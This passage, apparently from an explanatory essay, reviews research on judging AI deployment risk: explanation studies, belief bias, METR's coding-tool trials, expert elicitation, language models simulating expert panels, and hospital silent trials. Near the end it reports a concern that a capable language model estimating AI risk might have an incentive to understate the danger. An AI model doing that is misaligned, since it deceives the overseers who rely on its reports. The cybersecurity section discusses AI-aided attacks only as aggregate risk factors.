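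2. Record the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Fit a simple formula g, which adds up weights for a small number of words, so that this sum is as small as possible: Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so g has to be accurate mainly for documents similar to it. The words in g and their weights are the explanation. For one post, LIME showed that a classifier trained on the original data relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

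The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers for up to six documents and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The test had four versions, each with 100 workers, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of picking the documents. In all four, the workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier, although the other one had the lower test error. They did best with LIME and with documents picked to cover the most influential words.

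For another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it called almost any animal in front of snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing the same photographs with the parts that influenced the predictions highlighted. The number who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

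### Why these results don't carry far

The workers already had the domain knowledge the task required, since most people can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The test therefore shows that people can judge a model without knowing machine learning, but not that they can do so without knowing the subject matter.

Ribeiro and colleagues made the same assumption when they programmed their simulated user to recognise untrustworthy features. Their results show how useful an explanation is to someone who already knows what to distrust. A crowd worker who saw "normal heart rate" among a model's reasons for calling a patient safe would have no reason to be suspicious, even if the patient took beta blockers.

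The flaws were also unusually easy to see. The researchers had chosen the wolf photographs so that snow predicted the correct label, and 12 of the 27 students suspected this before seeing any explanation. Real flaws can be much subtler, such as the kidney model's dependence on when doctors order blood tests.

The classifier comparison had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many workers would have chosen correctly without them. Explanations probably did help, since people in an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite looked at many mistakes on the same discussion posts and still missed the problem. The wolf test had no separate comparison group either. The same students answered the same questions twice, and the repetition may have made some suspicious.

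Moreover, the workers only had to choose between the classifiers. Nobody asked them to estimate error rates, though even the better classifier got 31% of the web pages wrong. A hospital that wants to calculate deployment risk needs such estimates as well as a ranking.

### Belief bias

People can do well on tests like these by preferring the model whose reasons look more sensible. A related habit is belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by how well it fits prior beliefs instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The argument is equally valid with cats in place of birds, but people are more likely to reject the bird version because its conclusion is harder to believe.

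González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested what happens when common sense is less help. They used three models that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage:

- a good model
- a weaker model, which scored about 20 points lower out of 100
- an absurd model, which they trained to pick the first place where the last word of the question appears in the passage

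Crowd workers compared the good model with one of the others. They saw the words that had influenced each model highlighted and chose the model they expected to perform better. The researchers produced the highlighting with either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each word. Integrated gradients, which have theoretical advantages, add up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

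| Comparison | Correct choices, plain gradients | Correct choices, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and absurd model | 89% | 95% |
| Good model and weaker model | 85% | 52% |

With integrated gradients, the workers' accuracy fell from 95% to about chance. González and colleagues argue that the workers could no longer rely on belief bias, because both models now behaved roughly as a person would expect.

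Belief bias can't be the whole explanation, since workers with plain gradients lost only four points. Integrated gradients may have been harder to read. In the harder comparison, about half of the comments from workers who used them complained of irrelevant highlighting, against about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues suggest that engineers might get more out of the method, but they tested only crowd workers. A hospital that tried both methods only on the easy comparison would not have learned that integrated gradients fail on the harder one.

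Another of their experiments shows belief bias more directly. Workers had to predict the absurd model's answers, and they saw its actual answer after each question. Without highlighting, they predicted the model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. These figures exclude each worker's first 15 questions, which served as practice. Some workers may not have been trying very hard, but highlighting raised their success at predicting the model's answers to 58% or 69%, depending on the method.

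Models A and B are more like the harder comparison, because both are reasonable and Model A could well rely on the symptoms most people would expect. It fails on the new ward if those symptoms mean something different there, which people can't tell from common sense. Doctors also judge a model by what they already believe, but their beliefs come partly from treating patients like these.

Asking more non-specialists doesn't solve this problem, because they tend to share the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose everyone's estimate of the new ward's share is too low by 10 percentage points, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the hospital averages n estimates, the typical (root-mean-square) error is:

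√(10² + 15² / n)

This is about 18 points for one person and 10.1 points for a hundred people, because averaging nearly cancels the independent errors but leaves the shared one.

A shared belief helps when it is true. Ribeiro and colleagues also had workers delete words they thought the worse text classifier should ignore. When the researchers picked the documents to cover the influential words, the workers removed about 200 words on average, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of the workers. Three rounds of deletions took a worker under 11 minutes and made the classifier much more accurate on the new web pages.

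### Data scientists who don't know the data

Data scientists have the statistical training that most crowd workers lack. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most were unfamiliar with the dataset.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. The explanation tool displayed the jump, but only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about it. One participant couldn't think of a reason for the jump but decided that it "makes sense" because the tool showed it.

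On average, the participants caught 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Their training did help with some problems. For example, ten of them questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated its readiness for deployment about as highly as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants gave a favourable rating.

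People who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. Statistical skill seems to offer some protection, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. The survey shows that statistical training wasn't enough, but it had no comparison group of people who knew the census data well, so it can't show whether that knowledge would have been enough. Participants also had little to lose by approving a bad model, and might be more careful at work.

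In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), 43 people with some machine learning experience compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from wrongly labelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. The participants studied 32 images with both models' predictions. They then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a new image, and three about which to deploy at a station if the company most wanted to avoid a particular kind of error.

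Participants without explanations were right 67.8% of the time. Six other groups saw images with the influential areas highlighted by different methods and at different stages of the task. Their accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 80.0%, but no group's accuracy differed from the first group's by a statistically significant amount. With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

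One kind of highlighting, which Im and colleagues called the oracle, gave away the right answer by design. Of the people who saw it, 42% described how the models differed in their false alarms on cars and other vehicles, compared with 17% of those who saw no explanations. Even so, they did not choose significantly better. Noticing a fault is easier than working out what it means for a particular station. Knowing how many cars pass the station's camera would help with that, and the staff there could provide this information.

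### Explanations at higher stakes

Non-specialists may also overestimate how much an explanation protects them from a model's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In some, workers saw a model's prediction of a bird's species with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Depending on the type of explanation, they believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones.

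The researchers then asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before the workers would use it instead of one with explanations. On average, the workers wanted this much extra accuracy:

| Stakes | Example | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Identifying birds for science or education | 6.2 percentage points |
| Medium | Recognising goods at an automatic checkout | 8.2 points |
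| High | Understanding the scene around a self-driving car | 10.9 points |

Suppose one model for a self-driving car is right 85% of the time and gives explanations, and another is right 95% of the time but gives none. Someone with the average preference would give up as much as 10.9 points of accuracy for explanations, so they would choose the first model even though it makes three times as many errors.

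This could be sensible if the explanations let people catch enough of the extra errors, but the same kinds of explanation had failed to expose more than half of the wrong predictions about birds. The workers answered a hypothetical question, and probably few of them knew much about birds. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would use experts in the field or the model's actual users.

### Language models on unfamiliar questions

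A hospital model receives whatever patients arrive, but people choose what to ask a general-purpose language model. The share of each kind of case in the formula for deployment risk then depends on what users think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the model's accuracy in use as:

Σ_x h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

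Here h(x | f) is the share of uses in which people ask model f question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A model that knows more can therefore do worse in use. In one of their examples, the first model can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for that, so it is always right. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Anyone who sees it solve the hardest problems will probably trust it with all three. If people ask it the three kinds of question equally often, it is right two-thirds of the time.

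Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from online participants to study how people generalise from a model's success on one question to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. In one understandable mistake, participants who saw Llama 2, an older model, answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong.

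The researchers then scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched what the models could do. If someone believes with probability b that an answer will be right, the score for that question is:

- b, if the answer is right
- α · (1 − b), if the answer is wrong

Here α is how many times worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so thresholds of 50% and 99% correspond to α values of 1 and 99. The researchers rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

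GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold, but the worst at 99%. At the higher threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given its wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

The ranking at high stakes is weak evidence against GPT-4, because all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers also took the beliefs in this test from a model fitted to the survey, not directly from people. The language models are now old, and people may have since learned more about where such models fail. It is a more reliable finding that people were overconfident about all eight models' wrong answers.

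Even people with domain knowledge may wrongly assume that a model's skills go together the way a person's do. A mathematics teacher knows that students who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, and might expect the same of a language model. It's safer to test the model on the questions that people plan to ask it, which someone who knows the workplace can help list.

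### Three kinds of missing knowledge

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses lay people and legal professionals as two baselines for judging contracts. Lay people thought hidden fees were unfair and that customers had only partly consented to them, but still expected courts to enforce them. The legal professionals were more sceptical. A company that wants to know which of its model's drafting errors would matter in court should therefore ask lawyers.

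*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from AI explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Explanations may make up for some missing experience, but even the less experienced participants were clinicians.

A language model simulating an expert may not be a good substitute for a real one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that language models gave medical answers credit for appropriate uncertainty more often than clinicians did. Real experts can also be too trusting. In Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), half of the 33 physicians surveyed trusted false AI diagnoses.

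"Non-specialist" can describe people with quite different gaps in their knowledge. At the hypothetical hospital, the gaps might look like this:

| What the person lacks | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | A data scientist who has worked with the hospital's records for years | Finds a normal heart rate reassuring in a patient who takes beta blockers |
| Knowledge of the place | A cardiologist from another city | Doesn't know how many patients the new ward will take, or that the night shift mutes alerts |
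| Knowledge of statistics | The head nurse of the new ward | Thinks that a model with 94% accuracy gives alerts that are right 94% of the time |

The nurse's mistake is large. On the existing wards, Model A classifies 94% of patients correctly. Per 1,000 patients, it flags 40 urgent cases and raises 50 false alarms, so only 44% of its alerts are correct.

However, a gap in statistical knowledge is the easiest to work around, because an analyst can ask the nurse for counts out of 1,000 patients and do the arithmetic. The nurse counts as a domain expert and the data scientist doesn't, because rewording the question won't make someone mention beta blockers if they don't know what the drugs do.

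The experiments fit this distinction. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers knew the subject but not machine learning, and did well. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists had the opposite strengths, and many missed the planted faults. But the tasks differed so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

Non-specialists can also learn. Hoogland needed only a day with inspectors and some interviews to see which variables to cut back in the Dutch vehicle model. A data scientist who spends a day on the ward could probably ask the nurses much better questions, but would need longer to learn medicine.

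### The standing of the people affected

Most patients lack all three kinds of knowledge, but there is a good argument for asking them how bad an error would be. Doctors know more about what happens after a missed diagnosis, but they have less authority on how much those consequences matter to the patient.

The loss c from mistake e in a case of kind s can be divided along these lines:

c(e, s) = Σ_o P(o | e, s) · v(o)

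Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | e, s) is its probability after the mistake, and v(o) is how bad it is. Doctors can estimate the probabilities, and patients can say how bad each outcome would be for them.

Suppose a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination, which counts as a loss of 1. A doctor estimates that a missed urgent case has an 80% chance of leading to a longer illness and a 20% chance of causing permanent damage. If patients consider these outcomes 5 and 80 times as bad as the examination, the loss from a missed case is 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 80 = 20. If they consider permanent damage only 40 times as bad, the loss is 12. Patients can therefore change the ratio of the two losses without estimating any probabilities.

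Experts on AI may be better at estimating how likely a harm is, but that gives them no special right to decide how bad it is compared with other harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harms in ten areas, including physical injury, privacy and democratic norms. It acknowledges that comparing these areas takes difficult judgements, such as how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

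One objection is that people may misjudge what an outcome would be like. A healthy person may find it hard to imagine living with a damaged heart, so the hospital should also ask former patients. Another is that the people affected have conflicting interests. Someone whose heart attack went unnoticed will probably care more about missed cases than someone who waited for hours while doctors dealt with false alarms. A child in danger and a family under a mistaken investigation have a similar conflict. An average could hide this conflict, and the hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's losses.

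People's preferences may also depend on factual mistakes. The workers in Kim and colleagues' studies may have wanted explanations because they value being able to question a machine. That preference is reasonable, and an expert can't overrule it just by knowing more about the model. But if the workers wanted explanations because they expected explanations to expose errors, they were often wrong. An analyst could tell them how many wrong predictions people had believed, then ask again how much accuracy they would give up for explanations.

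## How accurate expert estimates of deployment risk are

A head nurse's estimates about a new ward can be wrong, even though the nurse knows far more about the ward than a crowd worker does. Researchers can check how accurate experts are when the experts wrote down an estimate and someone later measured the answer. One of the clearest cases involving AI comes from software development.

### A trial of AI coding tools

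*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their own project for five years on average, so they knew both the field and the particular code in which they would use the AI tools.

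The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks in the project, such as bugs to fix.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work and reported the time, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The effect they all tried to predict was:

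S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

| | Change in time (S) | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured over 246 tasks | +19% | 119 minutes |

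All three groups expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been small. But every forecast was far outside that interval.

The developers had just done the work and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, which may be the most worrying result for anyone who relies on experts. One possible reason is that each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so could not compare the two times. A nurse who has used an alert system for a year is in much the same position, because the nurse cannot know how the year would have gone without it.

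The developers were closer to the truth than the outside experts, by about 15 percentage points. This is only weak evidence for the value of domain knowledge, since the developers forecast their own tasks one by one while the outsiders predicted the overall result. Earlier experiments may also have misled the outsiders. Two had found that AI made coding 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, whereas the projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

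The developers knew the code, and nearly all of them had used a language model before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. They don't claim that AI slows down developers in general, or that later tools would do so even in these projects.

### What happened with newer tools

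METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

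Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developers withhold 40 of the tasks that AI helps with from the experiment, the measured saving will be only 8%. METR therefore thinks the tools of early 2026 probably save more time than its raw results suggest, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

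The original forecast of a 24% saving lies inside the new interval for the returning developers, so a forecast that was badly wrong about the tools of early 2025 may have been about right for later tools. An estimate of deployment risk applies to one version of a model in one place, and a hospital that updates the model needs a new estimate.

The quantity people estimate also matters. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would otherwise have taken too long to be worth building. The survey answers are self-reports, which METR's first trial showed can be far from measured values.

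### Testing whether experts are overconfident

The developers forecast a single time for each condition, so the trial could show that they were biased but not whether they were overconfident. Testing for overconfidence requires experts to give ranges, as they do in Cooke's method, so that an analyst can count how often the true value falls inside them.

Hanea and Nane report that giving more weight to experts who did well on the test questions improves a panel's ranges, which suggests that experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty.

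Finding out which experts are overconfident takes many questions. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges really do contain the truth 90% of the time, and another's contain it only 70% of the time. The analyst decides to distrust anyone with too many misses:

| Test | Rule for distrusting an expert | Chance of distrusting the good expert | Chance of catching the overconfident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 5 or more misses | 4% | 76% |
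| 5 questions | 2 or more misses | 8% | 47% |

An analyst who uses five test questions is about as likely to miss an overconfident expert as to catch one. A hospital that asks each nurse a few test questions will learn little about any one nurse, but it can pool the answers to see whether the nurses as a group give ranges that are too narrow.

Good results on test questions may also be weak evidence of accuracy on questions of a different kind. In 2019, Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by dates from 2050 to 2300. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed 14 of the specialists' responses. With equal weights, the middle estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 120 millimetres, close to the published estimate with performance weights. The choice of weights made little difference to the central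 estimate, as Hanea and Nane would expect, but nobody can check that estimate against the actual rise until 2050.

### Language models in open-ended use

Unlike the sepsis model, which receives hospital records and produces alerts, a general-purpose language model may receive almost any question, and people may use its answers for almost anything. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, point out that the same fault can therefore carry different risks. For example, false information may be dangerous when someone asks about politics but harmless when someone is writing a story.

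"Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards" proposes a standard card for each risk, which records who could be harmed and how, what would have to happen first, and examples of harmful output. A developer can pick out the cards that apply to a planned use. The cards are deliberately qualitative, so they help developers list scenarios but not estimate how likely each one is.

Quantitative risk modelling adds the probabilities. Murray and colleagues, whose methodology uses the IDEA protocol to collect expert estimates, start with one scenario, such as a certain kind of attacker striking a certain kind of company. They split the expected damage into four factors:

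expected yearly damage = (number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker per year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per success)

An attack takes several steps, and its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous steps worked. The analysts first estimate these factors for attackers without useful AI, using past incidents and published statistics. Then they ask the experts to estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems.

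With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $5.0 million | $11.1 million |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the total more than doubles. Once experts have given estimates for several levels of difficulty, analysts can use a new AI system's benchmark result to look up its risk without calling another panel.

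Errors multiply in the same way. If an expert's estimate of every factor is 25% too high, the total is 2.4 times the true value. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but one person's errors often go in the same direction. The analysts therefore simulate many outcomes, taking all the factors in each one from a single expert chosen at random. The spread of the totals then reflects how optimistic or pessimistic each expert is overall.

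Murray and colleagues also settle what a best guess means, which the IDEA protocol leaves open. They treat it as the most likely value and, for quantities without a natural upper limit, fit a curve whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the limits for the new ward's patients are 100 and 400 and the most likely number is 200, this gives 217. The earlier straight-line assumption gave 233 from the same answers, so the choice of curve matters somewhat, though probably less than the nurse's own uncertainty.

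### Nine cybersecurity experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the scenarios, because a scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason.

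The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. This is partly expected, since probabilities are capped at 100% and the number of attackers isn't. But it may also reflect real uncertainty about how much a very capable AI system would help attackers.

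Murray and colleagues had no true values to compare the estimates with, so they tested the experts' confidence indirectly. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has some reason to doubt it and might be expected to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations went from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

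Some of the experts therefore seem to have been as confident when they disagreed with the others as when they agreed. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert with better information should be confident in an estimate far from the average. The correlation also doesn't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could score 1 even if they were all wrong by the same amount.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure one-third of the starting value for attackers without AI, and had apparently overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task under one risk factor, regardless of the task's difficulty. That expert may have thought that AI made no difference to this factor beyond a certain point, or may have been tired by the long questionnaire. An analyst can often tell which explanation is right by reading the expert's written reasons or asking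 the expert.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The figures depend partly on how well benchmark tasks represent real attacks, and the researchers found no suitable benchmark for some attack steps, such as deceiving a company's staff.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that meaningful estimates require deep knowledge of both AI and the field where it is used, and that people with both are even scarcer than experts in the field alone. The coding trial is consistent with this, since its developers knew their projects better than almost anyone and still misjudged what AI would do there. Jackson and colleagues expect this combined expertise to become more common as more people work with AI.

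Workshop participants also considered forecasters with strong track records on general questions. These forecasters can compete with specialists on some estimates, but it is still unclear whether they could judge how a particular AI ability helps with one step of an attack.

### Language models as simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz note that a US study of five nuclear power plants needed several hundred experts over several years. If language models could take the experts' place, an analyst could run a panel in an afternoon and repeat it whenever the evidence changed.

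In the cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate experts with five different professional backgrounds. On the scenario that the human panel had covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Once all the factors were multiplied together, the two panels' estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

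In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of the time would reduce the expected damage, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. Their written reasons included that unreliable tools could hinder attackers, but narrow ranges also contributed. For example, if the number of attacks without AI is most likely 200 but could be anything from 100 to 1,000, the formula above gives a mean of 317. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 200 but narrows the range to between 150 and 250, the mean drops to 200, and the estimated risk falls by more than a third because the expert has left out the worst outcomes.

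Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated expert panels on published results of AI systems from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five experts, simulated with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, to estimate it from the rest. The estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.91 and 0.98, and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points.

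The panels did well mainly because they knew which AI systems they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks fell below zero.

The individual ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. An analyst who used them in a risk calculation would understate the uncertainty.

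The test also covers benchmark results, not harm. A simulated expert can predict a missing test score from similar scores, but no one has comparable data from which to predict a harm. For harm, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the simulated panels with human ones.

In one comparison, two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI would succeed at one stage of an attack. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by an average of 5 points. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so at least one of them was off by 8.3 points or more on average. If the second panel was close to the truth, GPT-5.1 matched the less accurate estimates. Human experts and a model can also agree because they share a source of error, for example if the experts' views and the model's training data are based on the same alarming reports.

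Simulated experts are probably more alike than human ones. On another set of questions, two simulated experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's arguments. Two with the same background but different models differed by 4.8 points, and seeing the summaries hardly reduced the gap. A panel of five personas on one model is therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts, so agreement among the personas is not a good reason to trust their estimate.

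A simulated panel does have the advantage of showing where a question is unclear. Most of the simulated experts gave strangely low figures for the ransom paid after a successful attack. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000, and the experts' reasoning showed that they had started from the product of the two, $165,000. The researchers wanted the amount paid by those who pay. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human panel's. However, the researchers noticed the problem because they had human answers to compare with, and an analyst who uses a simulated panel to avoid the cost of a human one won't have those.

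*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five language models with 50 professionals. Both groups rated the risk of the same 18 answers from a fictional company about its security, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average rating was 1.94 and the professionals' was 3.60. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so the models and the professionals mostly agreed on which answers were riskier.

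Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. That would follow if the professionals' ratings were right, but the company is fictional, so its answers have no true risk value. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, and only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Most of the others had general technology jobs. The models may have rated the risk too low, or the professionals may have rated it too high for a company whose answers were mostly good. The correlation can't be used to tell which, because it would stay the same if everybody's ratings were cut in half.

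The senior professionals gave higher ratings than the others, at 3.87 against 3.12, and the models' rankings matched theirs better. This is some reason to take the higher ratings seriously. But experience could also make people too cautious, especially if others blame them for missed attacks but not for unnecessary precautions.

Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that when a language model estimates the risks of language models, any mistaken assumptions it has about what such systems can do will affect its estimates. A more capable model might even have an incentive to understate the danger. They recommend keeping simulated estimates but combining them with human oversight.

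### Silent trials

A hospital can check many of its experts' estimates in a silent trial, before the model affects any patient. The model runs on live data from the deployment environment, but staff don't see its predictions. The hospital stores the predictions and compares them with what later happened.

Suppose the hospital runs Models A and B silently for three months after the new ward opens. Before the start, the head nurse and the doctors write down the share of patients they expect on the ward and the error rates they fear there. The trial covers 2,000 patients, 400 of them on the new ward:

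| Quantity | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on the new ward | 20% | 0.9 points |
| Model A's missed cases on the new ward | 24 of 400, or 6% | 1.2 points |
| Model B's missed cases on the new ward | 8 of 400, or 2% | 0.7 points |

These figures are good enough to replace the experts' guesses, though three months in winter may not represent the whole year. The trial would also reveal practical faults that tests on old records can't, such as blood results that arrive too late for the model to use. The hospital could also check the staff's written estimates against the trial's results to see how accurate they were for the ward it is concerned about.

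Rare harms are harder to estimate. If a dangerous error never occurs among 2,000 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. (Dividing three by the number of patients gives an approximate 95% upper limit.) To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 patients with no such error. A doctor who can explain how the error would arise may give a more useful estimate than a short trial in which it never occurs.

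A silent trial also can't show what people will do with the output, such as whether they will mute an alert or rely on a prediction, because they don't see it. For example, running the coding tools in the background would have shown how often their code was correct, but the slowdown appeared only when developers used them.

Patients in a silent trial receive their usual care, and their outcomes reflect that care. A model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk would therefore appear to perform very well throughout the trial, because those patients would still be getting intensive care. They would be in danger once doctors acted on the model's advice. Only someone who knew that intensive care was keeping these patients alive could have warned the hospital.

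The trial is even weaker for a general-purpose language model. A company can run the model on questions that people have already asked, but in real use, each person's next question depends on the model's last answer. People also ask different kinds of questions once they have seen what the model can do.

### Whether measurement should replace judgement

METR's trial might suggest that nobody should ask experts about anything that can be measured, and Jackson and colleagues offer some support for this. They say that expert estimates are increasingly used partly to compensate for evaluations that don't reflect real conditions, and warn that relying on them too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement without reducing it. Better evaluations would leave less for experts to guess. For example, a hospital with admission records has no good reason to ask a nurse to estimate admissions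 from memory.

Some risks are too rare to measure in advance. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Demonstrating this by direct testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about catastrophic misuse of AI, where a risk model could be tested only after many of the events it should help to prevent had already happened.

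The effects of using a model cannot be measured before it is used either, and they can be hard to measure afterwards. In METR's second experiment, many developers who had come to depend on AI would no longer work without it, so the comparison group began to shrink. A hospital that wants to know how a model affects its patients should probably run a randomised trial early, before doctors consider it unreasonable to work without the model.

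Expert estimates may still be inaccurate. They may be least reliable where measurement is impossible, because experts also learn from data. Participants at the workshop said that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data. In the cybersecurity study, disagreement over quantities was greatest for the most capable AI systems, which were the least like anything the experts had seen.

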